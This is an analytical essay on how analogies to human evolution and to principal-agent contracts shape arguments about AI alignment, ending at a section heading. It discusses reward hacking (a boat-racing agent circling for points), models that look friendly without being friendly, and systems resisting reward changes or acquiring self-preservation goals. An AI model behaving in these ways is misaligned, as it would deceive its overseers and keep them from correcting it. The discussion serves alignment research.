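None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the teacher naming the analogy's limits. For instance, the pupils with the factory text might have learned more because the analogy was vivid, and the guidance in the lesson on day and night included more than a list of correspondences. A direct test would give one group only the analogy, a second group the analogy and its mapping, and a third group the analogy, its mapping and the known differences. Researchers could then check whether the third group made fewer false inferences and whether it still remembered the differences a month later.

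Asking readers to think of a rival comparison may not be an effective safeguard, though it seems easier. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino in which people had to invent a persuasive analogy for a situation that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. The film was used by 70% of people when the situation resembled it on the surface, but by only 30% when just the underlying relations matched. Someone asked for an alternative to the alien comparison is therefore more likely to think of a film robot than of a case that shares the relevant causes. Writers who want readers to weigh a rival comparison should supply one themselves.

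### From students to specialists

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who read a short text and answered questions about it soon afterwards. Many of the topics were new to them, some by design. AI researchers may spend years on a single comparison, know a great deal about existing models, and have opponents eager to point out where the comparison fails. The experiments therefore don't show that AI researchers' beliefs about AI come from careless analogies.

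Specialists may do better, for two reasons. Gentner notes that as people gain expertise, they get better at recalling cases that share only relations. Specialists can also reject an inference that contradicts what they know about the target, whereas readers of the robot story knew only what the story told them. This knowledge helps least when the target is a system that nobody has built.

Analogies can also mislead people with expertise. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Rand Spiro and his colleagues (1989) traced some of medical students' persistent misconceptions to simple analogies that had helped them at first. One analogy compared the parts of a muscle fibre to a rowing crew, which conveys the pulling movement but wrongly suggests that the parts move in unison, as oars do. Spiro and his colleagues recommended adding analogies, each chosen to correct what the previous one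 got wrong. Medical students know far more about muscles than the Los Angeles students knew about the Second World War, but they are still learners, and their teachers knew the right answer.

The experiments are a much better guide to people who meet a comparison briefly and then have to act. A legislator who reads a two-page briefing before a vote, or a journalist with an afternoon to write about a new model, is in much the same position as the students. Such people are also the least likely to ask which parts of the comparison were meant to hold.

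## Evolution and the training of models

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether human evolution is a good guide to AI training. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves, through an organism's own offspring or those of its relatives. Biologists call success at this "inclusive genetic fitness". Yet people use contraception, eat more ice cream than is healthy, and seldom try to have as many children as they can.

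In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Nate Soares argue that developers should not expect to get friendly systems by selecting ones that respond in a friendly way. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution as a cautionary tale, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Many critics object less to the biology than to how the argument matches parts of evolution to parts of training, and several have proposed their own pairings.

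### The rival mappings

| Human evolution (source) | Standard mapping | Byrnes's mapping | Pope's mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The programmers | A search over model designs and training settings |
| Genetic fitness | The training objective | What the programmers want | The goal of that search |
| The genome | Not specified | The code for training and running the model | The design and settings of one model |
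| Pleasure, pain and other innate rewards | Not specified | The reward function, which scores the model's actions | The training objective |
| Learning during a lifetime | Not specified | Training | One training run |
| An adult human | The trained model | The trained model | The trained model |
| The ancestral environment | Training | The place where the programmers test their design | The data for one training run |
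| The modern environment | Deployment | The world once the AI acts on its own | The data for a different training run |
| Culture | Not specified | Not specified | Results of one run that become data for the next |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the standard mapping. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed an alternative in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The code corresponds to the genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained player to an adult. Engineers take over the role of evolution.

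Byrnes later gave the engineers a counterpart, an imagined designer named Ev who worked on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted humans to have high genetic fitness. She wrote a learning algorithm for their brains and added sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sugary food. She tested and adjusted the design, then left people alone. They later invented video games, worried about the position of Jupiter, and took drugs to suppress the hunger she had given them.

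In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to the last step of the standard mapping. Each person's brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same design on different data, rather than as one model trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. On this view, the counterpart of deployment would be someone who grew up on the savannah moving to a city at thirty.

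Pope is right that no individual brain moved from the savannah to the city, but a defender of the standard mapping can answer that the genome did. It changed very little over that time, and it still gives newborns a taste for sugar. Whether anything was "trained" in one environment and "deployed" in another therefore depends on which part of a human corresponds to the trained model.

### What the trained model stands for

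Under the one-to-one rule, the trained model can have only one counterpart, but "humans" could mean the human genome, a newborn's brain or an adult. Each choice produces a different argument.

Suppose the trained model's counterpart in evolution is the genome. This pairing fits parallel connectivity best, because natural selection alters genomes and gradient descent alters parameters. It also preserves the move from one environment to another. But a genome has no goals; a person develops them later, while growing and learning. The comparison would therefore apply to goals that a model acquires after training, for instance from notes it keeps during a long task, and hardly at all to a model that learns little in use.

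A newborn's brain has drives but no views about careers or contraception. If a trained model were like a newborn's brain, its goals would depend mostly on what happened to it after release, and tests before release would miss them. The comparison could be a serious warning about a system that keeps learning for as long as it is in use, but it describes today's language models poorly, because they already know a great deal when developers release them.

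Defenders of the comparison usually have adults in mind, and adults do have goals. But natural selection affects an adult's brain only indirectly, by changing the genome, which affects how the brain grows and learns. In this comparison, therefore, gradient descent has to correspond to both natural selection and a lifetime of learning, which breaks the one-to-one rule.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that natural selection produces a kind of organism, while training produces a particular AI system. A genome could hardly guarantee that every adult, whatever their upbringing, would want something as abstract as genetic fitness. The equivalent failure in AI would come from trying to give a model the right goals by choosing only its architecture (how its parts connect) and its training settings, which nobody is doing.

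Defenders of the standard mapping can keep it by treating natural selection and learning as a single process that favours reproductive success and produces adults who want other things. This comparison is coarser but legitimate. However, they can't then appeal to features that belong only to natural selection, such as its slowness.

The same issue came up on LessWrong in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, where someone asked whether gradient descent is more like the brain's rule for changing its connections than like natural selection, which produced that rule. Byrnes answered that evolution mostly produces an algorithm for learning within a lifetime.

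### Who designs the learner

Byrnes (2021) expects the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to differ from evolution in at least one of three ways. AGI here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. For its development to resemble evolution, an automated search would first have to find the AGI's algorithm. Second, the search would have to do most of the design work, leaving people with little idea of how the result operates. Third, the finished AGI would have to think without the search still running, just as a person can answer a hard question without needing several generations of descendants to do it.

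He points out that engineers who copy nature don't usually copy evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed flying machines. People also invented, understood and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms.

Byrnes thinks automated search suits programs that need little compute to run but are far too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels pictures, for example, can run thousands of times a second but has to capture what every sort of truck looks like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but work by fairly simple principles. Searching over them would take a lot of compute, because each candidate would have to be run, and the result would be something people could have written themselves. He also expects that a program nobody understood would run many orders of magnitude slower than one that programmers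 could optimise.

GPT-3 is a difficult case for this argument. Gradient descent found its parameters, nobody could tell what they did by inspecting them, and the model answered questions without further training. Byrnes conceded that such a model learns in a sense, because its later layers use the results of earlier ones, but he doubted that this would be enough for AGI. He expected an AGI to keep updating itself as it worked, so that what it learned in the first half of a problem would change how it approached the second half.

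Language models have since become far more capable, and they can write down intermediate results and reread them without changing their parameters. This makes Byrnes's prediction less certain. If today's methods lead to AGI, gradient descent will have done much of the design work that he expected people to do. His pairing of the genome with the code would still be reasonable, since people write the code.

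Although Byrnes rejected the standard mapping, he wrote that he expected very difficult inner alignment problems whether people designed an AGI or an automated search produced it. He had no idea which of the two would be easier to make safe.

### Learned goals can differ from the objective

People draw at least three conclusions from the evolution comparison, and they need different support. The most modest is that a system can end up with goals other than the one its training rewarded. Supporting this requires only one case in which a process favoured one thing and produced an agent that pursued another.

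Each mapping supplies such a case. The standard mapping has people who use contraception, and Byrnes's has Ev's humans, who override the drives she gave them. Even learning within a lifetime, which Pope considers a better guide to AI, doesn't make people simply pursue reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts this conclusion and considers it about the strongest that evolution can support. The comparison also encouraged laboratory experiments in which trained systems competently pursued the wrong goal, so the conclusion no longer depends on evolution.

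Some critics deny that humans are an example of misalignment. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, compares natural selection to the whole technology economy and AI research industry. He measures success by roughly how many times genes replicate, and counts extinction as zero. Humans are a spectacular success by that measure, since more than eight billion are alive.

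Soares had defended the opposite view a year earlier, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asked readers whether they would agree to die if something that maximised the fitness of their genes would take their place, an offer that would tempt hardly anyone. The online supplement to the 2025 book makes a similar point in *A lot of people want kids*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents would eventually welcome a treatment that made children immune to illness by replacing all the DNA in their cells with other molecular machinery. This suggests that people value children and not the propagation of DNA. As further evidence, they note that sperm banks have to pay donors.

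*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that natural selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An organism could easily carry extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not make it fitter. Parents who passed on their traits without DNA would therefore still be doing what selection favours. This is a good answer to the example about DNA, but it doesn't explain contraception. A commenter on the post observed that people have many more children than chance would produce, but many fewer than they could. The commenter would probably call an AI "inner misaligned" if it had the same relationship to its training signal.

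Cannell looks at what has happened so far, while Soares asks what people would choose if they had more options. An AI system may do what its developers want today because it has no other way to get what it wants. Its record would then meet Cannell's standard but would be little evidence of whether it meets Soares's.

### Whether they probably will differ

As Barnett objected, evolution is much weaker evidence that an AI system's goals will *probably* differ from its training objective. An argument for that needs a cause that made human goals diverge from genetic fitness and that also operates when developers train a model. There are several candidates:

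| Possible cause of the divergence in humans | Does it operate in training? |
|---|---|
| Selection responds to what organisms do, not to why they do it | Mostly, since developers usually score a model's output |
| Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not value it | Not for language models, which learn about human values from text |
| The genome is too small to specify detailed goals | No, since gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly |
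| New options appeared that selection had never had a chance to penalise | Partly, since developers can train a model again if they notice the problem in time |

Pope has emphasised that ancestral humans lacked the concept of genetic fitness. If none of them ever thought about it, then none valued it more than others did, and natural selection had no variation to work on. That would explain why people don't care about fitness without implying anything about a model that has read millions of pages about what people want. But the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. Our ancestors did understand what grandchildren were, and a strong desire for many of them would have helped spread their genes, yet comfort, status and curiosity often matter more to people.

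The size of the genome leads to a stranger disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement. The human genome has 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four letters, or 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Much of this is repetitive, and each generation of selection can add only a few bits. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates how each of a model's billions or trillions of parameters affected its predictions on each batch of text.

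Yudkowsky and Soares consider it bad news that developers have a far more precise tool than natural selection. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to deception, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it can make a model behave in a friendly way without making it friendly.

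Both readings start from the same known difference, but neither follows from it. A neural network has more room than a genome, so training could produce either an elaborate imitation of friendliness or real friendliness in more detail than genes could specify. The dispute is about which of these solutions gradient descent tends to find. Researchers could study that in neural networks without referring to evolution.

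Ice cream illustrates the problem of new options. A summary of Pope's views in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a desire for it. Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can penalise a model for behaviour they dislike, as long as they see it and can still retrain the model. Ev would not have had this advantage after she left people alone, and Byrnes thinks people will eventually let AGIs act without detailed human knowledge or approval. His comparison is therefore most relevant to systems that invent new technologies faster than their developers can review them.

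In the discussion of *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, one defender suggested that the real argument doesn't need evolution. When an optimisation process adjusts many parameters to achieve a low loss, we can't tell from the low loss how the system achieves it. So we can't be confident about how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations unless we study it further. This is close to what Norton asks for, a general fact that covers both cases, with evolution as one example. But it supports only uncertainty about a model's goals. To conclude that they will probably be bad, we would also have to argue that most of the goals compatible with a low loss are bad and that training doesn't favour the good ones.

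Comparing training to learning within a lifetime suggests a milder conclusion than comparing it to natural selection. People's values usually have a lot to do with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without any, even if they became very powerful. There are also billions of people to study and only one human species. These are good reasons to prefer the comparison with lifetime learning, though people share innate drives that an AI system need not have.

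*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that we should stop comparing model training to evolution because we have better evidence. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the death toll of the next war. But we shouldn't use it to estimate the deaths in a war already under way, when we have direct evidence about that war. Likewise, researchers can now get direct evidence about trained models by testing how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

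Defenders can reply that they are worried about future systems. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist says he brings up human evolution because it is our only example of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. That reason grows weaker as models become more general, because each is another example that researchers can examine.

### The sharp left turn

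The boldest conclusion drawn from the comparison with evolution is that AI capabilities will increase suddenly and alignment won't keep up. Soares called this the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. The comparison supports this only if whatever made human capabilities increase suddenly has a counterpart in AI.

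Pope offers an explanation of the human case. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives and nearly all of it is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, which natural selection has changed slightly. Humans found a way round this by passing knowledge on through culture. Pope estimates the size of the effect by supposing that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

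2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in culture, about 126,000 updates persist for each generation of natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The figures are guesses, and the calculation treats an update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection, though Pope thinks it is probably worth more. His conclusion can hold despite a large error. If a brain update were worth only a thousandth as much as a generation of selection, culture would still be over 100 times faster.

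Training has no comparable waste for a breakthrough to remove. Gradient descent keeps what a model learns from one batch to the next, and developers put most of their computation into a single large run. They often start a new model from scratch, but each leading model takes much more computation to train than the last. If each took ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have taken only about 11% as much as the new one, so recovering all of that computation would be useful but not revolutionary.

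Pope says that to reproduce the human jump, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its explosions, because they can choose not to use landmines.

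A reader later asked whether training models to write very long chains of reasoning meets these conditions, since a model may do a lot of work before training changes it. One answer was that developers can set up training to respond to the contents of the reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot respond to what an organism saw or thought. The model also begins each problem with what it already knows about human values, unlike a newborn. These are good replies, but they depend on how developers train the model. If developers reward only the final answer, training becomes more like natural selection.

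Byrnes returned to the subject in January 2025, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and located the jump in open-ended autonomous learning instead. People have basically the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools, yet people now make nuclear weapons. They got there by discovering things and building on them, without a teacher or a designer improving their brains. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI gains this kind of learning, which he thought current systems lacked.

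Pope's calculation doesn't refute this version, because Byrnes relies not on wasted computation but on the relation that a system able to judge new ideas for itself will move far beyond what its teachers knew. Human history supports that relation, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will gain the ability suddenly. They may well gain it gradually, by working alone for longer and checking more of their own results.

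Pope also thinks fast progress could come from AI systems contributing to AI research or gathering new training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects that adopting any of the advances would do little damage to any of the techniques, apart from those that depend on a model's internal structure. This prediction is untested, and Pope recommends choosing some of the 88 pairs at random and testing them.

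### Three levels at which to compare takeoffs

"Takeoff" refers to the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Comparisons between takeoff and evolution are easier to follow if we separate three levels, an approach adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. The outer algorithm is the process that searches for an intelligent system. The inner algorithm is the system found by that search. The effects are what that system does in the world.

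Yudkowsky has argued that a small change in the inner algorithm had huge effects, since humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they achieve. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, responds with a claim about the outer algorithm. Natural selection did not favour humanlike achievements for most of its history, so progress looked sudden when the pressures changed. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, which should make progress smoother. The two could therefore agree on all the facts about chimpanzees and still disagree about AI.

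"Sudden" can also describe either a change in a system or a change in its effects. Christiano measures takeoff by its effects, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A model could improve abruptly on tests while output keeps growing slowly, because companies take time to adopt it. Conversely, human output began to grow rapidly without any great change in the brain.

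Estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI depend heavily on whether the forecaster compares training to evolution or to one human lifetime. Ajeya Cotra's draft forecast put the computation performed over the whole of animal evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. Using one human lifetime instead gives about 10²⁴. This choice alone changes the estimate by a factor of 10¹⁷. The largest training runs had already reached the lower figure by the end of 2021 without transforming the world, and Cotra thought that figure unlikely to be right. She gave the higher one a weight of 10%.

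### Breeders and markets

No one directs natural selection, so it is an odd match for a company that trains a model on purpose. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, proposes a comparison with breeding, where someone chooses the traits. A breeder can watch the animals, stop when something goes wrong and select for a different trait. Christiano has suggested that if careful people bred humans for friendliness, the process would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

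Selective breeding matches the developers' role better than natural selection does, but both work through a small genome. Breeding also has its own failures, such as dogs that were bred for flat faces and struggle to breathe. Breeders could see this problem and often carried on anyway, so it was a problem of incentives rather than hidden goals.

*The selfish machine* uses evolution for a different purpose. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection requires traits that vary, are inherited, and affect survival and reproduction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet these conditions because companies offer different models, build new versions from old ones, and drop those that fail in the market. In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to competition between companies, and gradient descent is only part of how they produce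 the next generation of models.

This mapping could predict which traits will spread through the industry, but not what a single training run will teach a model. Someone who says that evolution made humans disregard their genes, and then that competition will make AI selfish, is using two different mappings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What the standard argument assumes

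*Resources for Chapter 4*, the index to that part of the book's supplement, notes that the chapter itself discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore well aware that the two processes differ. Writing out the mapping shows what they and other defenders have to assume for the differences not to matter:

- Gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and lifetime learning combined, and the trained model to an adult.
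- The right test of alignment is what an agent would do with more options, not how well things have gone so far.
- Human goals diverged from fitness largely because selection responds only to results, and not because the genome was small or our ancestors lacked a concept.
- Among the systems that score well in training, gradient descent tends to find ones with the wrong goals.
- Developers won't notice and correct those goals in time.
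- For a sudden jump, something now prevents AI systems from building on what they learn, and it will stop doing so fairly quickly.

The mappings settle some of the arguments. Modern people are not ancestral humans placed in a new environment, so any comparison between the shift to the modern environment and a model's deployment has to be about the genome. Evolution does show that a selected agent can pursue something other than what selection favoured. The human jump in capability gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI unless its cause has a counterpart in AI, so anyone defending the analogy has to name that counterpart.

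For the other assumptions, the mappings only show where the two sides disagree. Cannell and Soares disagree about what success means, and no biological discovery would resolve that. The disagreement about friendliness concerns what gradient descent tends to produce, so researchers have to study trained models to resolve it. Whether developers will catch a bad goal in time depends partly on the technology and partly on how closely they look. Natural selection had no developers, so it provides no evidence about either.

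## Contracts, firms and delegated tasks

Unlike natural selection, an employer has purposes, and hired workers do not always serve them. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades. Alignment researchers have spelled out the comparison between a hired agent and an AI system in more detail than most other analogies, and some have tested its predictions on AI systems.

### Paying for work that nobody can watch

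In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task and an agent is someone who carries it out. The principal-agent problem arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. The problem is called moral hazard when the principal cannot see what the agent does, and adverse selection when the agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as what the job will cost.

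Suppose that a project is worth 30 to the principal if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if she doesn't, and hard work costs her the equivalent of 3. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, so he offers a bonus b for success. She will work hard if:

0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 7.5

This is the incentive constraint. In the standard model, which *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) uses, the contract must also meet a participation constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well as she would elsewhere. With a bonus of 7.5, she can expect 0.8 × 7.5 − 3 = 3. If her best alternative is worth nothing, she gets 3 more than the principal would have to pay if he could watch her work. Economists call this extra an agency rent.

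The principal could avoid the rent by selling the agent the project for 21, which is its expected value after the cost of her work. She would then keep whatever it earned, so she would have a strong incentive to work hard. But few agents have that much money or would accept the risk.

Contracts also have gaps, because nobody can write a complete contract, one that states the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

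### Gaps in contracts and errors in rewards

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare such gaps to errors in a reward function. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could score well by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mistakes like this are as routine and unavoidable as gaps in contracts, and they pair the causes:

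| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards are wrong |
|---|---|
| The drafters can't think of every circumstance | The designers can't either, so the system has harmful side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a better reward costs too much |
| Nobody can describe a term clearly, or prove to a court that someone broke it | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
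| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill in what is missing |
| A party hides information or leaves a gap on purpose | The designers hide information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to keep its present reward |

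The first two rows match well because people with limited time and imagination write both documents. In the third row, the result is the same but the cause differs. A court needs better evidence and a developer needs a better training method, so a remedy for one may not help the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves say the last row carries over less obviously, since people don't bargain with a machine over its reward.

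One result from contract theory that seems especially useful is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 finding that a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers in, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, or not at all. The argument applies to any system that responds to rewards and has to trade one task against the other, even if it doesn't get tired or want money.

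They also reinterpret the sale of the project, which for an AI system would mean basing its reward on everything its owner cares about. A program that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and revenue and for avoiding bad publicity. That would penalise an offensive label that barely affects a narrow accuracy score. However, the company's interests can differ from the public's, and the program's reward would then differ from the public's interests in the same way.

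### From learning machines to companies

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, set out a broader comparison in the format that philosophers of analogy recommend. They cite Hesse on horizontal and vertical relations, Keynes on the positive and negative analogy, Gentner on structure, and Bartha on what makes an argument strong. Their main argument runs in the opposite direction from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's, with machine learning as the source and the economy as the target. In substance, their table is this:

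| | Machine-learning systems (source) | Economic systems (target) |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Are complex and adaptive, and seek a reward under explicit and implicit constraints | Are complex and adaptive, and seek a reward under explicit and implicit constraints, including laws |
| P₂ | Should ideally act in ways that benefit society | Should ideally act in ways that benefit society |
| P₃ | Face the alignment problem, with the six causes of wrong rewards | Face the principal-agent problem, with the six causes of gaps in contracts |
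| Q | Work better with more implicit specifications than with explicit ones | Would also work better with them (the hypothetical analogy) |

LaCroix and Bengio's evidence for Q in the source is the success of deep learning. Programmers had tried for years to write rules for tasks such as translation and image recognition, but networks that learned from examples did far better. There is also a mathematical reason. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces, and each piece could in principle become a written rule, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio conclude that governments should rely less on detailed rules for companies and more on broad principles that people interpret case by case.

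The word "implicit" means different things in the source and the target. Developers usually train a network with an explicit numerical score, and the knowledge it acquires is implicit. In the proposal for companies, the standard is implicit. A network also gets its score on millions of examples, while a company may wait years for a court to decide whether it acted responsibly. So the causal connection that made learning succeed may be missing from the target. The proposal might still be good, but lawyers' long experience with broad standards and detailed rules is better evidence for it than progress in translation.

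LaCroix and Bengio say that they list no negative analogy. This is a serious omission by their own criteria, because the guidelines they take from Bartha include the rule that differences weaken an argument. One obvious difference is that companies and their staff need fair warning of what the law forbids, whereas a network doesn't.

### The missing column

The literature on contracts and AI supplies much of what a negative analogy would contain. In this table, the human agent is again the source:

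| Human agent (source) | AI system (target) | What may fail to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A court enforces the contract and fills its gaps | Training applies the reward as written | Neutral interpretation of what the parties meant |
| Wages come out of the principal's pocket | A reward in training is only a number | The trade-off between strong incentives and the principal's share |
| The agent can refuse the job or leave | A model in training can do neither | The participation constraint |
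| The agent shares a culture with the principal | A system may know its norms without giving them any weight | Unwritten terms |
| The agent has her own aims before she signs | Training changes the system itself | A fixed conflict of interest |

LaCroix and Bengio give fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on new data, as their example of a third party completing a contract. But if the developer does this, the principal is rewriting its own contract, whereas a court is useful to both parties because neither controls it.

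Wages matter because much of contract theory concerns how to divide money. In the example above, the principal hesitates to offer a large bonus because he has to pay it. A developer can multiply every reward by ten at no cost, so results about the smallest adequate bonus have little bearing on training. They may still apply to a company that sells the work of AI agents, since it has costs and keeps a profit. A separate question is whether a model trained on human writing works harder when offered money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests this by giving models puzzles with and without such an offer, and with and without a human persona.

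Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus most on shared culture. They borrow an example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed, so her real contract includes terms that nobody wrote down. She would also know to ignore the vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies.

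They think an aligned system would need to predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action. The first ability now seems more achievable, because a language model can readily explain why people don't want broken vases. But a system could have it without the second, just as a thief can know that people condemn theft and still steal.

The difference in the last row can prevent a conflict of interest or create one. An employer has to work around what an employee wants, while a developer may be able to train a system to want the right thing. But training may also create a conflict that nobody intended. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents already acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and that economists' terms therefore fit them. If so, the conflict of interest moves from the negative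 analogy to the positive one for those systems. A business that uses another company's finished model is closer to an employer than the developer is, because it usually can't retrain the model from scratch.

Renegotiation is an example of a row that could change as systems become more capable. An employer who wants to change a contract needs the employee's agreement, and often has to pay for it, while today's developers simply retrain the model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system able to resist changes to its reward might have to be "bought out". They also consider whether such a system's willingness to seek human advice would reveal its aims, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. But they point out that it could limit its requests to matters where it already agreed with people.

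### Why the best choice often touches a limit

The strongest relation in LaCroix and Bengio's paper concerns optimisation under constraints. Suppose a company makes x tonnes of one product, at a profit of 3 per tonne, and y tonnes of another, at a profit of 2. One law limits its total output to 4 tonnes and another limits the first product to 3. The company's problem is:

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0

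The permitted region has four corners. Profit is 0 at (0, 0), 9 at (3, 0), 8 at (0, 4) and 11 at (3, 1). No other permitted point does better than 11, because:

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3 = 11

The two sides are equal only when x + y = 4 and x = 3, so the best point lies on both legal limits. The company would also gain from looser laws, since raising the total limit by one tonne would add 2 to its profit and raising the limit on the first product by one tonne would add 1. LaCroix and Bengio point to corporate lobbying as evidence that real companies are in this position.

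The proof doesn't refer to companies, so it also shows that an AI system that maximises a linear score within linear limits will end up on those limits. Norton asks for this kind of fact, one that covers both cases, and once we have it we don't need the analogy. The score doesn't have to be linear, as long as from every point inside the limits some small step would raise it, because then no point inside can be the best.

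But if returns diminish, the result can be different. Keep the same limits and change the profit to:

4x − 2x² + 2y − y²

The first product's profit peaks at x = 1 and the second's at y = 1. The best point is therefore (1, 1), with a profit of 3, and it touches none of the limits. This company would gain nothing from looser laws. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that their boundary result does not always hold and mention non-convex problems, which can have several peaks. This example has a single smooth peak, so the result can also fail in ordinary cases.

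The difference matters when a law is slightly wrong. If harm begins at a total output of 3.9 tonnes, the first company causes it while obeying the law, and the second stays well below that level. Someone who warns that AI systems will exploit every loophole should therefore explain why the score keeps rising up to the limit. They should also show that the system maximises the score, because training may stop well short of the best possible result.

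Economic models of AI use contain interior solutions too. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that chooses how many tokens a language model spends on a task. The principal sees only the quality of the answer, measured by accuracy, and gives the agent a share α of its value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off at a ceiling M:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

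Here k determines how quickly accuracy levels off. If each token costs c, the agent uses no tokens until its share α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that threshold, it uses x = (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens, and the principal does best by offering α = √τ.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 80%, k = 0.001 and c = 0.0032, so τ = 0.04. The principal offers a share of 0.2, and the agent spends about 1,609 tokens and reaches 64% accuracy. An agent that received the full value would spend about 3,219 tokens and reach 76.8%. Both parties stop before reaching any limit, because another token would cost the agent more than it brought in, and a larger share would do the same for the principal.

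A boundary can reappear when the agent also chooses between a cheap model and a better one. The agent switches to the better model only above a certain share, and the principal may do best by offering exactly that share. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of models on mathematics and general knowledge questions, and simple learning algorithms came close to the predicted choices for both principal and agent. Because those algorithms adjust to whatever earns more, their success shows that the parties could learn the solution by trial and error, but not that a language model making the choices would find it.

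### Agents more capable than their principals

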